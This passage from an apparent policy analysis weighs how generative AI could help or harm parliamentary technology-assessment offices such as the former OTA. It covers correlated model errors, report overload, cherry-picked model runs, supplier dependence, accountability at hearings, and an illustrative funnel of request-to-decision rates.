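| Lateness | Eased | Climate scientists at least doubled their speed with an AI draft, though TAB saved little time on complex work |
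| Too few clients | Unchanged | Requests for hearings fell in Denmark even though all parties praised the office |
| Duplication | Worsened | The Flemish parliament closed its institute because others could supposedly do the work better, and chatbots are now among the others |
| Charges of bias | Worsened | American voters of both parties saw a Democratic lean in nearly all models |
| No public voice | Unchanged | Models can sort public comments, but the opinions they simulate vary less than real ones |
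| Easy closure | Worsened | The British government wound down its own chatbot once commercial ones had caught up |

The mark for lateness covers only research and drafting, not the time a cross-party group takes to choose topics and approve a text.

An office could do more to change the second row than any other, by using AI to answer questions from ordinary members. But those members now have their own chatbots and might see no reason to ask an office.

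An office can best answer the charge of duplication by offering what a chatbot cannot, such as experts who will defend a finding in public and a board that includes legislators. These are also slow and expensive to provide, so an office that used AI mainly to cut costs would weaken that answer. The Congressional Research Service also lists high cost among the complaints about OTA. AI would help with that, but OTA's small budget did not protect it from closure.

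An office might settle for simulated public input, because a model can imitate a citizens' forum for a few dollars. The people who would have taken part would still have no say.

### Failures that AI adds

Getting advice from several bodies makes a parliament safer only if those bodies make different mistakes. Suppose, for illustration, that three offices each have a 20% chance of overlooking a particular danger. If they work independently, all three will overlook it about once in 125 times. If the oversight comes from a model that all three rely on, they will all overlook it one time in five. There is little direct evidence of how often this happens in policy work, but errors can spread between documents. The head of the South African department told parliament that the fake references came from a Chilean document that officials had translated, although she would not confirm that the officials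 had simply copied the references over. When NOTUS searched for the title of the invented asthma paper, the only result was Kennedy's report. An AI system that searches the web could now find that title in a US government document.

AI could also produce more reports than committee staff can read. If staff had time to read 21 of OTA's thirty or so documents a year and AI raised the total to 300, the share they read would fall from about 70% to 7%. They could have AI summarise the rest, but the summaries might omit important qualifications. Companies and campaign groups can use AI to produce reports just as easily, which might help an established office, because overloaded staff will turn to names they know.

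Anyone who dislikes a model's answer can run the model again. If a model concludes that a product is safe in one run out of five, someone who runs it ten times has an 89% chance of getting that conclusion at least once, and can publish that run without mentioning the others. Politicians could always look for a friendly consultant, but a consultant costs money and may talk to journalists. The best safeguard is to save every run automatically, instead of deleting prompts after a week as the US transport department does.

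Dependence on a supplier involves skills as well as contracts. Mehler and colleagues cite early experiments in which generative AI weakened people's critical thinking. When members of the South African parliament asked whether the government had the expertise to lead policy on AI, Malatsi replied, "The truth of the matter is we don't." A department without that expertise can neither check a model's draft properly nor manage without it. An office that replaced its analysts with AI might lose its own expertise within a few years, and would struggle to hire the analysts back when the supplier raised its prices or withdrew the model.

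The last added failure would be that lawmakers at a hearing could not question the people who produced the text. When OTA presented its polygraph review in 1983, members could question the people responsible for it. In May 2026 the South African committee questioned a minister and two senior officials, who could describe the process but had not written the passages at issue. The two officials who had used ChatGPT were suspended and unnamed.

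An official could put a member's question to the model during the hearing, and would probably get a fluent answer. But the model would be composing a new explanation, which might have nothing to do with how the claim got into the report. Cooper faced a similar problem when the government's lawyer told him that not every grant programme would have to cover body literacy or abstinence. He replied that these qualifications might be sensible, but they "were proposed by counsel, not the agency", and a court can consider only the reasons an agency gave when it decided. AI-assisted analysis avoids the problem if the expert who signs it understands it well enough to answer for every important claim.

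### How far low demand caps the effect

The failures above affect different steps between a request and a decision. The table below illustrates these steps with invented numbers, starting from 1,000 technologies on which an office could usefully report. Each percentage is the chance that an analysis passes a step after passing all the earlier ones, and the last column is the product of these percentages.

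| Office | Someone asks | In time | Staff read it | Both sides believe it | Someone acts | All five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 20% | 40% | 70% | 60% | 30% | 1.0% |
| Always on time | 20% | 100% | 70% | 60% | 30% | 2.5% |
| Always on time, but less trusted | 20% | 100% | 70% | 40% | 30% | 1.7% |
| Slow, but with more requests | 50% | 40% | 70% | 60% | 30% | 2.5% |
| Always on time, with more requests | 50% | 100% | 70% | 60% | 30% | 6.3% |

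The slow office affects about 10 decisions out of 1,000. Perfect timeliness raises this to 25, a large relative improvement, but the analysis still has no effect on the other 975 technologies. For 800 of those, nobody asked for a report. Even if staff read every report, both parties believed it and someone always acted on it, the office could affect at most 200 decisions unless more people asked for reports.

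As the third row shows, if using AI lowered the chance that both sides believe a report from 60% to 40%, an office would lose about half of its gain from speed. If the chance fell to 24%, the whole gain would disappear.

Raising the request rate from 20% to 50% helps the slow office as much as delivering every report on time. It could also help more, because the rate could rise above 50%. "Someone asks" should include people who look for a report later. In 1987, a Senate committee used an OTA polygraph review that a different committee had requested.

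The table treats the steps as separate, but faster answers could lead to more requests. Some members may not ask because they expect an answer to take 18 months, and might ask if it took two weeks. If perfect timeliness also raised requests from 20% to 30%, the total would be 3.8% instead of 2.5%. If H.R. 10946 becomes law and Congress funds the office, counting requests in its first two years would show whether faster answers lead more members to ask.
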